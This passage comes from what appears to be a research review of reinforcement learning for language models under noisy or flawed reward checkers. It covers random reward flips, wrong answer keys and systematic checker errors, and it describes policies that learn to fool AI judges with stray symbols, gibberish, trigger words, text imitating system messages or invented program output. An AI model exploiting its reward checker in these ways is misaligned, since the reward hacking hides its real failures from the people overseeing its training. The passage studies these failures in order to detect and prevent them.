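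| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the theory in every row, and the gains were roughly proportional to J. The policy achieved 73 percent of the clean gain at J = 0.7, and 40 or 23 percent at J = 0.3. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a small negative value, possibly because the software gave zero to answers that ran over the length limit, which may have lowered the real J.

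At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain this. When a judge rejects most answers, the few it accepts get large advantages. For a question that the policy gets right 13 percent of the time, with groups of eight answers, the push toward right answers is about a quarter stronger with a judge that makes only false negatives than with one that makes only false positives.

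These runs support the claim about direction, but they were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up. After the two passes, random errors had reduced the policy's accuracy at every noise level.

### Flipping whole groups or single answers

Other experiments found much smaller losses. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and flipped the rewards for randomly chosen questions, so that every right answer to them scored 0 and every wrong one scored 1. With 40 percent of questions flipped, J is 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent without flips. Training collapsed when 50 percent of questions were flipped.

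Lv and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason during pretraining and that even wrong answers contain reasoning worth reinforcing. To test this, they rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" and ignored correctness. Accuracy peaked at 70.21 percent, then fell because the model kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space.

Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero accuracy when 30 percent of questions were flipped. Even with correct rewards, it had done much worse than the Qwen models. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. The training method may have contributed. Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each score with a separate model's estimate instead of the group average used in GRPO. If all the answers to a flipped question are wrong, PPO can reinforce all of them, whereas GRPO learns nothing because they score the same.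 Such all-wrong groups are most common when a model is seldom right.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared patterns of reward flips in GRPO training. Their policies wrote short Python programs, and the reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. Flipping a whole group changes each reward r to 1 − r, which negates every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the original, so it keeps its original sign for any p below one half.

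Flipping single answers gives the same average scores but disturbs the comparisons within a group. The table shows final scores on 90 validation problems, with 10 percent of verdicts flipped:

| What the researchers flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for a single answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
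| A single test result for a single answer | 0.852 | 0.864 |

For both models, single-answer flips did more damage than group flips, though the exact differences are uncertain because most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs. Lv and colleagues had expected single-answer flips to have little effect on final performance.

Groups in which every answer is correct may explain much of the difference. Flipping the whole group gives every answer a score of 0, so the policy learns nothing from it. But if each answer is flipped separately at a 10 percent rate, about 81 percent of all-correct groups of 16 contain at least one wrongly rejected answer. If there is exactly one, its advantage is −3.75, so training strongly discourages a correct answer. The policy produces more all-correct groups as it improves.

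With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B's average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean result at noise rates up to 20 percent and within about 2 points at 30 percent. The 95 percent interval for the change at 20 percent noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is still possible. Each run's best score was 8 points below the clean result at 40 percent noise and 30 points below at 50 percent. Even at 50 percent, the policy did better than the untrained model, probably because the researchers never flipped a separate penalty for leaving out the code block, so the policy could still learn to format its answers.

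A judge that occasionally misreads an answer makes errors more like single-answer flips than group flips. The group-flip results therefore probably overstate how much random error a policy can tolerate.

### Random errors under a KL penalty

A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. With random errors, right answers outscore wrong ones by J on average, so under the earlier ideal result, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(βJ). At β = 2, a policy that starts at 50 percent accuracy reaches 88 percent with a perfect judge, but only 77 percent at J = 0.6. Further training doesn't help, because the policy at 77 percent already has the best balance between reward and penalty. Reducing the penalty to 60 percent of its strength would restore the 88 percent.

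El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the same happens in GRPO with standardized advantages. As long as J is positive, the policy ends up better than it started but strictly worse than it would with clean rewards. Rad and colleagues also find that a KL penalty leaves the policy at a level that depends on J, so the two analyses agree.

Gupta and Joshi report that random flips in El Mansouri's experiments lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Those runs used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, but not clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change the probability of a piece of text. Restoring clipping in a short follow-up raised the noisy result by about 6 points, so the setup probably accounts for some of the loss.

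If the error rates are known, subtracting ρ⁺ from a recorded score and dividing by J gives a number whose average equals the true score. GRPO's standardization would cancel this change, so El Mansouri and colleagues apply their correction after standardization. They tested it with real reward models, estimating the error rates from data, and accuracy improved by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

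### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, but they studied a different kind of error. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the model's own wrong answers as the answer key. A wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up.

The J formula shows how harmful this can be. Suppose 50 percent of a policy's answers to a question are right, 30 percent match the wrong key, and 20 percent are wrong in other ways. The checker rejects every right answer and accepts 60 percent of the wrong ones, so J is 1 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.6. Because the keys came from the model's own mistakes, matches were common. The average reward during training was 149 percent higher than with correct keys.

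Earlier work by Shao and colleagues used the same kind of data and found results within 5 points of clean training. Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly wrong keys with GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence checker, an AI judge and samples reviewed by hand. They removed 16.4 percent of the keys, mostly because they were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and for others the original checker had not recognized an equivalent form. After training on only the remaining wrong keys, accuracy was 9 points lower than with correct keys on MATH-500, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two other sets of competition problems.

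Even so, the model did slightly better than before training with one attempt per problem. Rewarding it only for putting its answer in a box worked about as well, so the improvement probably came from formatting. With several attempts per problem, the model did up to 6.1 points worse than before training.

The losses grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 at 100 percent. Corrections designed for random errors didn't help. When Zhu and Kang replaced the keys with random whole numbers, the model's accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. Here J is close to zero because almost no answers match, but a single chance match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.75. The policy may have collapsed because it had almost nothing to learn from except these chance matches.

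Human mistakes can have a similar effect. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models were 5 to 12 percent less accurate when trained on the original questions than when trained on the corrected ones.

These results do not conflict with the tolerance that Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues observed. Random flips weaken the training signal, but it still favors right answers, whereas a wrong key rewards a wrong answer every time.

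### Gains from random rewards

The J formula does not easily explain why the random rewards mentioned earlier improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points. A coin toss has J = 0, so it should not produce any systematic change. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse in the same experiment (Shao et al., 2025). The Qwen gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

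Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gains. Shao and colleagues attribute them to clipping, which can favor text that the model already tends to produce. Qwen already tends to solve problems in the style of computer code, which works well. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in pretraining. Gupta and Joshi cite its finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems word for word from the first 60 percent of the text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. A third group argues that the effect of clipping is too small and that strong models from any model family can benefit. The gains on an OLMo-2 checkpoint described earlier also suggest that the gains are not unique to Qwen.

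A small gap between clean and noisy training can mean that the policy learned from the correct part of the signal, or that almost any reward could have improved it. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, training scored 70.21 percent when it rewarded stock phrases and 72.02 percent when 40 percent of the rewards were flipped. The closeness of these scores is weak evidence that the policy learned much from the rewards that were still correct, though the collapse at 50 percent flips suggests that it learned something from them. A random-reward run, a second family of models and test problems newer than the model would help distinguish these possibilities. The concern is widespread because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

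### Errors in preference labels

Random errors can also enter a stage earlier, in the human comparisons that train a reward model. If a share c of the labels are swapped at random, an answer that people truly prefer with probability P appears to win with probability c + (1 − 2c)P. This is the earlier formula with both error rates equal to c. For example, a two-point lead in score means people prefer the better answer 88 percent of the time. With 20 percent of labels swapped, it appears to win 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a one-point lead, so the better answer still ranks first.

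A test that checks only the ranking can therefore miss the damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained two reward models on a public set of human preferences and swapped between 0 and 50 percent of the labels. The average lead halved at 16 percent swaps for the smaller, 86-million-parameter model and at 33 percent for the larger, 2-billion-parameter one. Yet ranking accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 10 percent swaps, and the smaller model still ranked more than 61 percent of pairs correctly at 30 percent swaps.

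Lv and colleagues observed a similar loss of spread in reward models trained for different lengths of time. As ranking accuracy fell from 85 to 75 to 65 percent, the variance of the scores fell from 0.19 to 0.12 to 0.07. Policies trained with the first two were almost equally good, but the one trained with the third was clearly worse. The experiment can't separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of lower variance.

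When better answers outscore worse ones by a smaller margin, the effect depends on the method. Under a KL penalty, a smaller margin weakens the pull toward better answers. GRPO without a penalty rescales the scores, and best-of-N selection uses only their order, so shrinking every margin by the same factor would do no harm. In practice, though, smaller margins make it easier for flaws in the reward model to change the order.

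Wu tested this with best-of-N selection from up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, using the reward model trained on unswapped labels as the gold standard. The gain from selection shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and disappeared at 50 percent. Every corrupted reward model still scored its selected answers higher as N increased, so anyone looking only at those scores would have thought selection was working. Checking ranking accuracy would have revealed the problem at 50 percent, where accuracy had fallen to chance, but moderate corruption is harder to notice.

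Random label errors don't necessarily produce random scoring errors. A trained reward model gives the same answer the same score each time, and when the labels contain little information, it can rely on superficial features. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Training a policy on such scores would consistently favor longer answers, even though the labelers had made no consistent mistake.

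Real labeling errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. When Wu swapped the 30 percent of pairs with the narrowest leads, the reward models lost almost all their signal, while swapping the 30 percent with the widest leads did much less damage. People are most likely to disagree or make mistakes on close comparisons, so random swaps may understate the harm from ordinary human error.

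## Consistent scoring errors

A policy can learn to cause or avoid many systematic errors, but not random ones. Egashira and colleagues studied the consequences by planting errors in the arithmetic experiments mentioned earlier.

The questions were sums of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions and four answers to each. The flawed checker supplied the rewards, and a perfect checker measured true accuracy.

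### Four outcomes

Egashira and colleagues name four training outcomes. Training is ideal if the checker makes practically no errors, and delayed if accuracy lags but ends at a similar level. It plateaus if accuracy levels off below the ideal, and collapses if accuracy eventually falls, usually to a very low level.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions after training.

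| What the checker gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers with a certain formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers without that mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10 percent of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
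| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| (Model before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Egashira and colleagues classify random errors and systematic false negatives as delays. The evidence for this is weaker in two of the OLMo runs, which ended 9 and 13.5 points below clean training. They might have caught up with more steps, but the experiment doesn't show that.

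False positives do much more harm than false negatives only when the errors are systematic. When the errors were random, OLMo lost more from false negatives, while Qwen lost slightly more from false positives. Plesner and colleagues caution that their runs with unequal error rates cannot separate the two effects in general.

### Why false negatives mostly delay learning

A checker with a planted false negative rewards an answer only if it is correct and lacks the trigger, the property that sets off the error. A policy can still earn full reward by answering correctly without the trigger, and the flawed checker then gives it the same scores as a perfect one would.

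The delay comes from the early steps, when few answers are both right and free of the trigger. If 20 percent of a policy's answers are right and 80 percent of all answers, right or wrong, contain the trigger, then 4 percent of answers earn a reward. A group of four answers then has a 15 percent chance of containing at least one rewarded answer, compared with 59 percent under a perfect checker. The policy learns nothing from the other groups. As the trigger becomes rarer, the share of useful groups rises to what it would be under a perfect checker.

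In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every answer that an automatic language detector classified as English, which at first included almost every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that led the detector to misclassify the text. The false negative rate then fell quickly and accuracy improved, though after a longer delay than with the formatting mark.

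As with the formatting mark, accuracy recovered but the original style did not. English answers always scored zero, so training never rewarded a return to English. Someone who asked the trained Qwen model in English for a sum would probably get the right number with an explanation in Chinese.

A policy can avoid a false negative only if the checker accepts some of its right answers. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in one subject area, training on that area can at best plateau.

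### Why systematic false positives do more damage

With a planted false positive, the checker rewards an answer if it is right or contains the trigger. Training makes this error more frequent because wrong answers can earn full reward. When the checker accepted approximate answers, for example, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, and learning stalled.

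The damage also depends on what the policy does when it produces the trigger. Rewarding "Certainly" led the models to open with "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and then work through the problem as usual, mostly correctly. Accuracy improved until the word appeared in every response, then levelled off.

Rewarding "python" led the models to write short Python programs, which they had no means of running, and then make up the output. One such answer to the sum above was −33.054 instead of 79.637. Training reinforced this whole way of answering, and accuracy collapsed.

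A policy whose score has plateaued may still be able to solve the problems. With 16 sampled answers per question, the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" flaw got at least one right on 90.0 percent of questions, compared with 91.0 percent after clean training. The flawed training had mainly failed to make Qwen reliable. The gap was larger for OLMo, at 82.6 against 96.2 percent. The flawed training also taught Qwen less than its rise from 20.6 to 64.3 percent suggests, because the untrained model already scored 53.3 percent with less random sampling.

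Some systematic false positives are hard to exploit. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range. The policies had trouble hitting the range consistently, the false positive rate usually stayed below 30 percent, and most runs were only delayed. The damage was greatest for ranges around 300 tokens, about the length answers reached in clean training anyway.

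### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues use a quantity called conditional advantage to measure whether a trigger tends to accompany good or bad work. They calculate each answer's advantage from the perfect checker's scores, written A*(y), and average it over the answers that contain the trigger t:

C(t) = (sum of A*(y) over the answers containing t) / (number of answers containing t)

Suppose a policy gives eight answers to a question and four are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of +0.94 and each wrong one −0.94. Three phrases occur in the answers as follows:

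| Phrase | Right answers with it | Wrong answers with it | Conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 3 | 1 | (3 × 0.94 − 1 × 0.94) / 4 = +0.47 |
| "python" | 0 | 2 | (−2 × 0.94) / 2 = −0.94 |
| "step" | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Multiplying the conditional advantage by the phrase's frequency gives about 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.23 for "Certainly" and 0.25 × (−0.94) = −0.23 for "python". Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, this product equals the covariance between the phrase and the true advantage. Under a perfect checker, "Certainly" would therefore tend to spread and "python" would tend to disappear.

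To test how the two factors combine, the researchers ran about 60 further OLMo training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases occurred in 5 to 15 percent of the starting model's answers. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
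| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at the start. Correct answers tended to contain these phrases, so training spread them along with correct work until they were in nearly every answer. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common and did little harm if they were rare. With the phrase "Reason step by", which comes from the instructions in the prompt, the policy ended up repeating those instructions instead of answering.

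A rare trigger can fade even though the flawed checker gives full marks to every answer that contains it, probably because correct answers earn full marks too. When only 20 percent of ordinary answers are right, an answer with the trigger scores 0.8 points more than an ordinary one on average, but this lead shrinks to 0.1 once 90 percent are right. If a trigger is rare and seldom occurs in right answers, the policy can become good at the task before the trigger spreads.

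The results for unreliable triggers fit this account. When the checker accepted wrong "python" answers 80 percent of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first, as before, then began to recover after about step 100 but stayed below the clean level. At 50 percent, the policies did not exploit the flaw and training was close to ideal. At that rate, a made-up program earned 0.5 on average, less than an ordinary answer earns once the policy is right more than half the time.

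Starting frequency depends on the model, so the same flaw can ruin one policy and leave another untouched. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, and its accuracy rose much as it did with a perfect checker. Lyu and colleagues use a related product, exposure, to predict which of a judge's natural flaws a policy will exploit first. Conditional advantage is harder to use because developers need a suspected trigger and a sample of answers with trustworthy scores.

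### Average error rates can mislead

One experiment compared a two-sided tolerance, which accepts wrong answers that are slightly too high or too low, with a one-sided tolerance, which accepts only those on one side. The one-sided tolerance covers half the range, so it makes fewer errors at the start, but it did more harm, especially to OLMo, and could turn a plateau into a collapse.

A checker that accepts errors on only one side of the right answer rewards bias, while accepting them equally on both sides just stops rewarding precision. If the right answer is 100 and the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, a policy whose answers scatter evenly around its target does best by aiming at 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the policy does best by aiming at 105.

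A judge's average error rate can therefore rank flaws in the wrong order, and so can J, which measures how much signal is left after random errors. The checker that rejected English rejected almost every right answer at the start, so its J was close to zero, yet it only delayed training. Some triggers that led to total collapse began with very low false positive rates, so their J was close to one.

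Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured the effect of error structure more directly. They took answers by Qwen3-1.7B-Base to 636 mathematics questions, changed some of the verdicts, and calculated how training would change the model's parameters. They then calculated the cosine between this update and the update under correct verdicts, which is 1 if the two have the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

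| Share of verdicts flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by a length rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The length rule rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. At an error rate of 31 percent, it turned the update slightly away from the correct direction, while the same number of random flips did not change the update's direction.

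Consistent scoring errors affect the trained policy more than unrelated ones because training adds up small pushes from many questions. If 100 errors push in unrelated directions, their total is only about 10 times as large as a single error. If they all push the same way, the total is 100 times as large and grows as fast as the correct signal.

Errors that are consistent within each question can still cancel across questions. Wilson and colleagues tested a reward for the most common answer in each group, regardless of whether it was right. It scored 7.5 percent of answers incorrectly, but the cosine was 0.997 because the mistakes on different questions had little in common. But the measurement covers single updates, and small differences can accumulate. In training runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, taking the most common of 64 answers solved 77.2 percent of MATH-500 problems after training with this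 reward and 84.5 percent after training with correct rewards.

### Occasional use of a perfect checker

Developers may have a reliable checker that is too expensive to use all the time. Egashira and colleagues therefore alternated between a flawed checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to delay learning rather than let it plateau. Once every answer contained the trigger, the flawed checker gave them all the same score, so the policy learned almost entirely from the steps that used the perfect checker.

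Using the perfect checker on some steps worked much less well against collapse. When it was used on one step in ten, accuracy still collapsed, only slightly more slowly. Using it on every second step prevented the collapse. In most cases, the policy kept the trigger even when its accuracy recovered, and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### How far the results generalize

The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger model, OLMo3-32B. But all the experiments used planted errors and one kind of arithmetic, and most used small models. Details also changed with the setup. For example, accepting approximate answers caused a plateau in the two main models but mostly a collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, probably because that model could already get close to the right answer.

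Real checkers can also have several flaws at once, and these interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" flaw with the one that rejects English, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly", and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

Naturally occurring false negatives are common and often systematic. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tests math checkers by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning. Four widely used checker setups accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of these rewrites. For one setup, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle.

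*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5 percent were correct. Two AI models had to agree before an answer counted as correct, and a review by hand confirmed 199 of 200. The most common causes of the wrongful rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation. When the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with this checker, it wrongly rejected about 20 percent of the answers. Early in training, it found no correct answer for 50 percent of the questions, when only 35 percent actually had none. The policy could learn nothing from the other 15 percent, whose correct answers were all rejected. The same mechanism delays learning in the arithmetic experiments.

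Xu and colleagues then trained a small model to recheck rejected answers. This raised average accuracy across four test sets from 51.8 to 54.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2 to 60.0 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Much of the gain came from a test set of answers that are hard to check, where Qwen2.5-7B improved from 58.6 to 68.7 percent. Its average on the other three sets barely changed (49.5 to 49.7 percent). The false negatives thus lowered the trained model's accuracy mostly on the kind of question that the checker handled badly.

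More training may not remove the loss caused by a consistent scoring error. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that rule-based checkers rejected 14 percent of correct answers on average, and more when a stronger model had written them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.0 percent on mathematics tests when trained with such a checker, and 57.3 percent when a small AI model rechecked the answers it rejected. The gap persisted as training continued.

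These results look more like a shallow plateau than a delay, perhaps because a policy cannot avoid every natural false negative. It can learn to leave out a formatting mark, but it has no access to the answer key, which might have "3 hours" or "180 minutes". *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It compared rule-based and AI checkers as supervisors for Qwen3-4B-Base and found little difference on questions with mostly numerical answers, but a large difference on questions with complex mathematical answers.

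Natural false positives can be disastrous or nearly harmless. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor included an AI checker they had trained. After about 450 steps, the policy began to exploit the checker with single symbols such as "{" or long gibberish, and true accuracy fell steeply.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found almost no harm from weak unit tests. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 basic Python tasks. One group of models was trained with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with about 100 extra tests per task instead. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and about half of their apparent false positives were actually wrong programs. But on new tasks the two groups differed by only 0.2 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.4 to 0.7. The share of false positives did not grow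 during training, and two other small models gave similar results.

One plausible reason for the contrast is that a brace could fool the AI checker on many different questions, whereas a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is usually useless for the next. The policy therefore had no general trick to learn from the weak tests. Zhang's models also had little improvement to lose, since even those trained with the extra tests gained less than 3 points on new tasks.

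## Which flaws a policy finds during training

A judge's mistake can affect training only if the policy writes an answer that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore use exposure to predict which flaws a policy will exploit. If the policy writes N answers per training step, produces a pattern with probability p (the policy's propensity), and the judge wrongly accepts it with probability f, the pattern has an exposure of

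N · p · f

rewards per step. Their runs use 256 answers per step. A pattern that makes up 2 percent of answers and fools the judge 60 percent of the time earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 rewards per step. One that makes up 0.5 percent of answers and fools the judge 90 percent of the time earns 1.2. Someone who tested only the judge would worry more about the second pattern, but the policy collects rewards for the first more than twice as fast.

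### Testing exposure with real judges

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of answer that can fool AI judges without solving the problem, including stray symbols, gibberish, unsupported claims to be correct, and text that imitates a system message. They had seven open models judge an example of each on 471 mathematics problems and recorded how often each model accepted it.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that on its own wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 samples. At that rate, even a judge that accepted them all would have given out less than 0.03 rewards per step. The researchers therefore planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the fine-tuning examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every pattern was rare in one policy and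 common in another, while the judges stayed the same.

They then ran GRPO 36 times, including three control runs without planted patterns, with a single judge as the only source of reward. A pattern counted as exploited once judge-accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs. The table compares three ways of ranking the patterns before training.

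| Patterns ranked by | Runs in which the top pattern was exploited first | Chance that an exploited pattern outranks an unexploited one |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 97% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 6 of 12 | 94% |
| Policy's propensity | 2 of 12 | 85% |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false positive rate nor the highest propensity. The last column, which covers the 24 runs with the four main judges, shows a much smaller advantage for exposure. Patterns that a judge hardly ever accepts don't spread, so the false positive rate alone rules out most patterns, but it is much less useful for predicting which of the rest the policy will exploit. The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation.

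Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. The step number was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so the policy would start exploiting the two example patterns at about steps 90 and 240. By step 240, the first pattern would long since have filled the policy's answers. The likely explanation is that a pattern must be rewarded a certain number of times before it takes over. In the main runs, the exploited patterns had each been rewarded between 234 and 804 times.

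No pattern with an exposure below 1.9 took off in the main runs, but 1.9 isn't a safe threshold in general. Those runs lasted 300 steps, and a longer run gives a rarer pattern more time to collect rewards. Policies can also exploit flaws that nobody planted. One learned to fool Huang and colleagues' checker after about 450 steps of ordinary training.

### Predictions recorded before training

A score may fit finished runs partly because of hindsight, so Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions for ten more runs before carrying them out.

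Four of the runs repeated an earlier run but blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, as a developer might patch a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three runs, and the false positive rate did so in none. Blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often did not change which pattern the policy exploited first. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, after which a different pattern spread.

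The one wrong prediction shows that exposure doesn't account for how often the judge accepts ordinary answers. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 percent of the time, but it also accepted 26 percent of the policy's answers overall. An answer using the pattern was therefore accepted only slightly more often than an ordinary one, and the pattern did not spread.

The other six runs used fewer planted examples. In the main runs, planted examples replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would be likely to include by accident. In these six runs, they made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the data and covered only two patterns per run. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern would come first and either the false positive rate or propensity predicted the other would. The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs.

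Exploitation also began within the predicted period in all six runs, though the periods were wide. In one run, the predicted period was steps 44 to 153, and exploitation started at step 60. Exploitation started earlier than the central estimate in every run, so the timing formula seems to underestimate how quickly a pattern spreads when it has few competitors.

### Later takeovers

In six runs, counting both the main and the additional ones, a second pattern spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. In three of the runs with two planted patterns, the second had replaced the first by step 300, even though its exposure before training was only 0.9 to 1.5.

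This happens because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, a pattern it accepts with probability f has an average advantage of about (f − q) / √(q(1 − q)). The table shows this advantage for the two example patterns.

| | At the start (q = 22%) | Once the first pattern fills the groups (q = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| First pattern, accepted 60% of the time | +0.92 | 0 |
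| Second pattern, accepted 90% of the time | +1.64 | +0.61 |

At the start, each use of the second pattern earns a larger advantage, but the first is four times as common, so training reinforces it more overall. Once nearly every answer uses the first pattern, its reward is only average and training stops reinforcing it. The second can still grow if the policy still produces it. In one run, the second pattern, which had the higher acceptance rate, had disappeared by then, and the first remained dominant.

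Exposure before training is therefore a guide to where exploitation starts. The judge's acceptance rate has more influence on where it ends up.

### Why hard prompts matter

The policy exploited patterns only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues called a problem hard if the original model got one or two of eight sampled answers right, and easy if it got five to seven right. With the four main judges, the policy exploited a pattern in 7 of 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 matching runs on easy ones. Some patterns on easy problems did not spread despite exposures as high as 9.4.

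The judges accepted 14.7 percent of the planted patterns on both easy and hard problems, but an accepted pattern tended to get a larger advantage on the hard ones. On a hard problem, an answer that fools the judge is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, while on an easy problem several correct answers also earn one. In a group of eight, an accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, and about 0.54 if six are accepted.

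Training on easy problems can even make a pattern rarer. Early in training, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted roughly 64 percent of all answers to easy problems. A pattern accepted 60 percent of the time is slightly below that average, so its average advantage is about −0.08, compared with +0.92 on hard problems. When Lyu and colleagues replaced exposure with a score that includes how a pattern's acceptance rate compares with the average, the figure in the last column of the first table rose from 97 to 99 percent, mostly because the new score ranked common patterns on easy problems lower.

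GRPO's division by the standard deviation is only part of the cause. Without it, an accepted answer would still have had about twice the advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The comparison is imperfect because the hard and easy problems came partly from different collections. Still, it agrees with the logic puzzles described earlier, where models far more often listed train names instead of finding a rule on the harder levels.

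A policy that improves quickly may become good at its training problems before any pattern that fools the judge becomes common, as with the rare triggers in the arithmetic experiments. But if developers keep adding harder problems, the rewards for fooling the judge stay high.

### Selection and learned exploitation

High exposure does not always lead to exploitation. In Zhang's experiment, described in the previous section, models trained with weak unit tests earned inflated rewards but scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks than models trained with more thorough tests. Before training, Zhang had preregistered the main analysis and the standard for success, which was a loss of less than 1.5 points. The upper limit of the estimated loss was 0.75 points.

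Zhang attributes this to selection, in which the tests reward mistakes the policy already makes, and the policy keeps making them at about the same rate. Learned exploitation would increase the share of these mistakes, because the rewards would train the policy to make them more often.

The share of false positives among rewarded programs hardly changed, from 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 percent in the last. The untrained models made the same errors. Zhang looked at 11 cases in which a task's tests kept accepting programs that gave a characteristic wrong output. In nine of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. The policy did not settle on a single trick either. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs Zhang confirmed as wrong were different.

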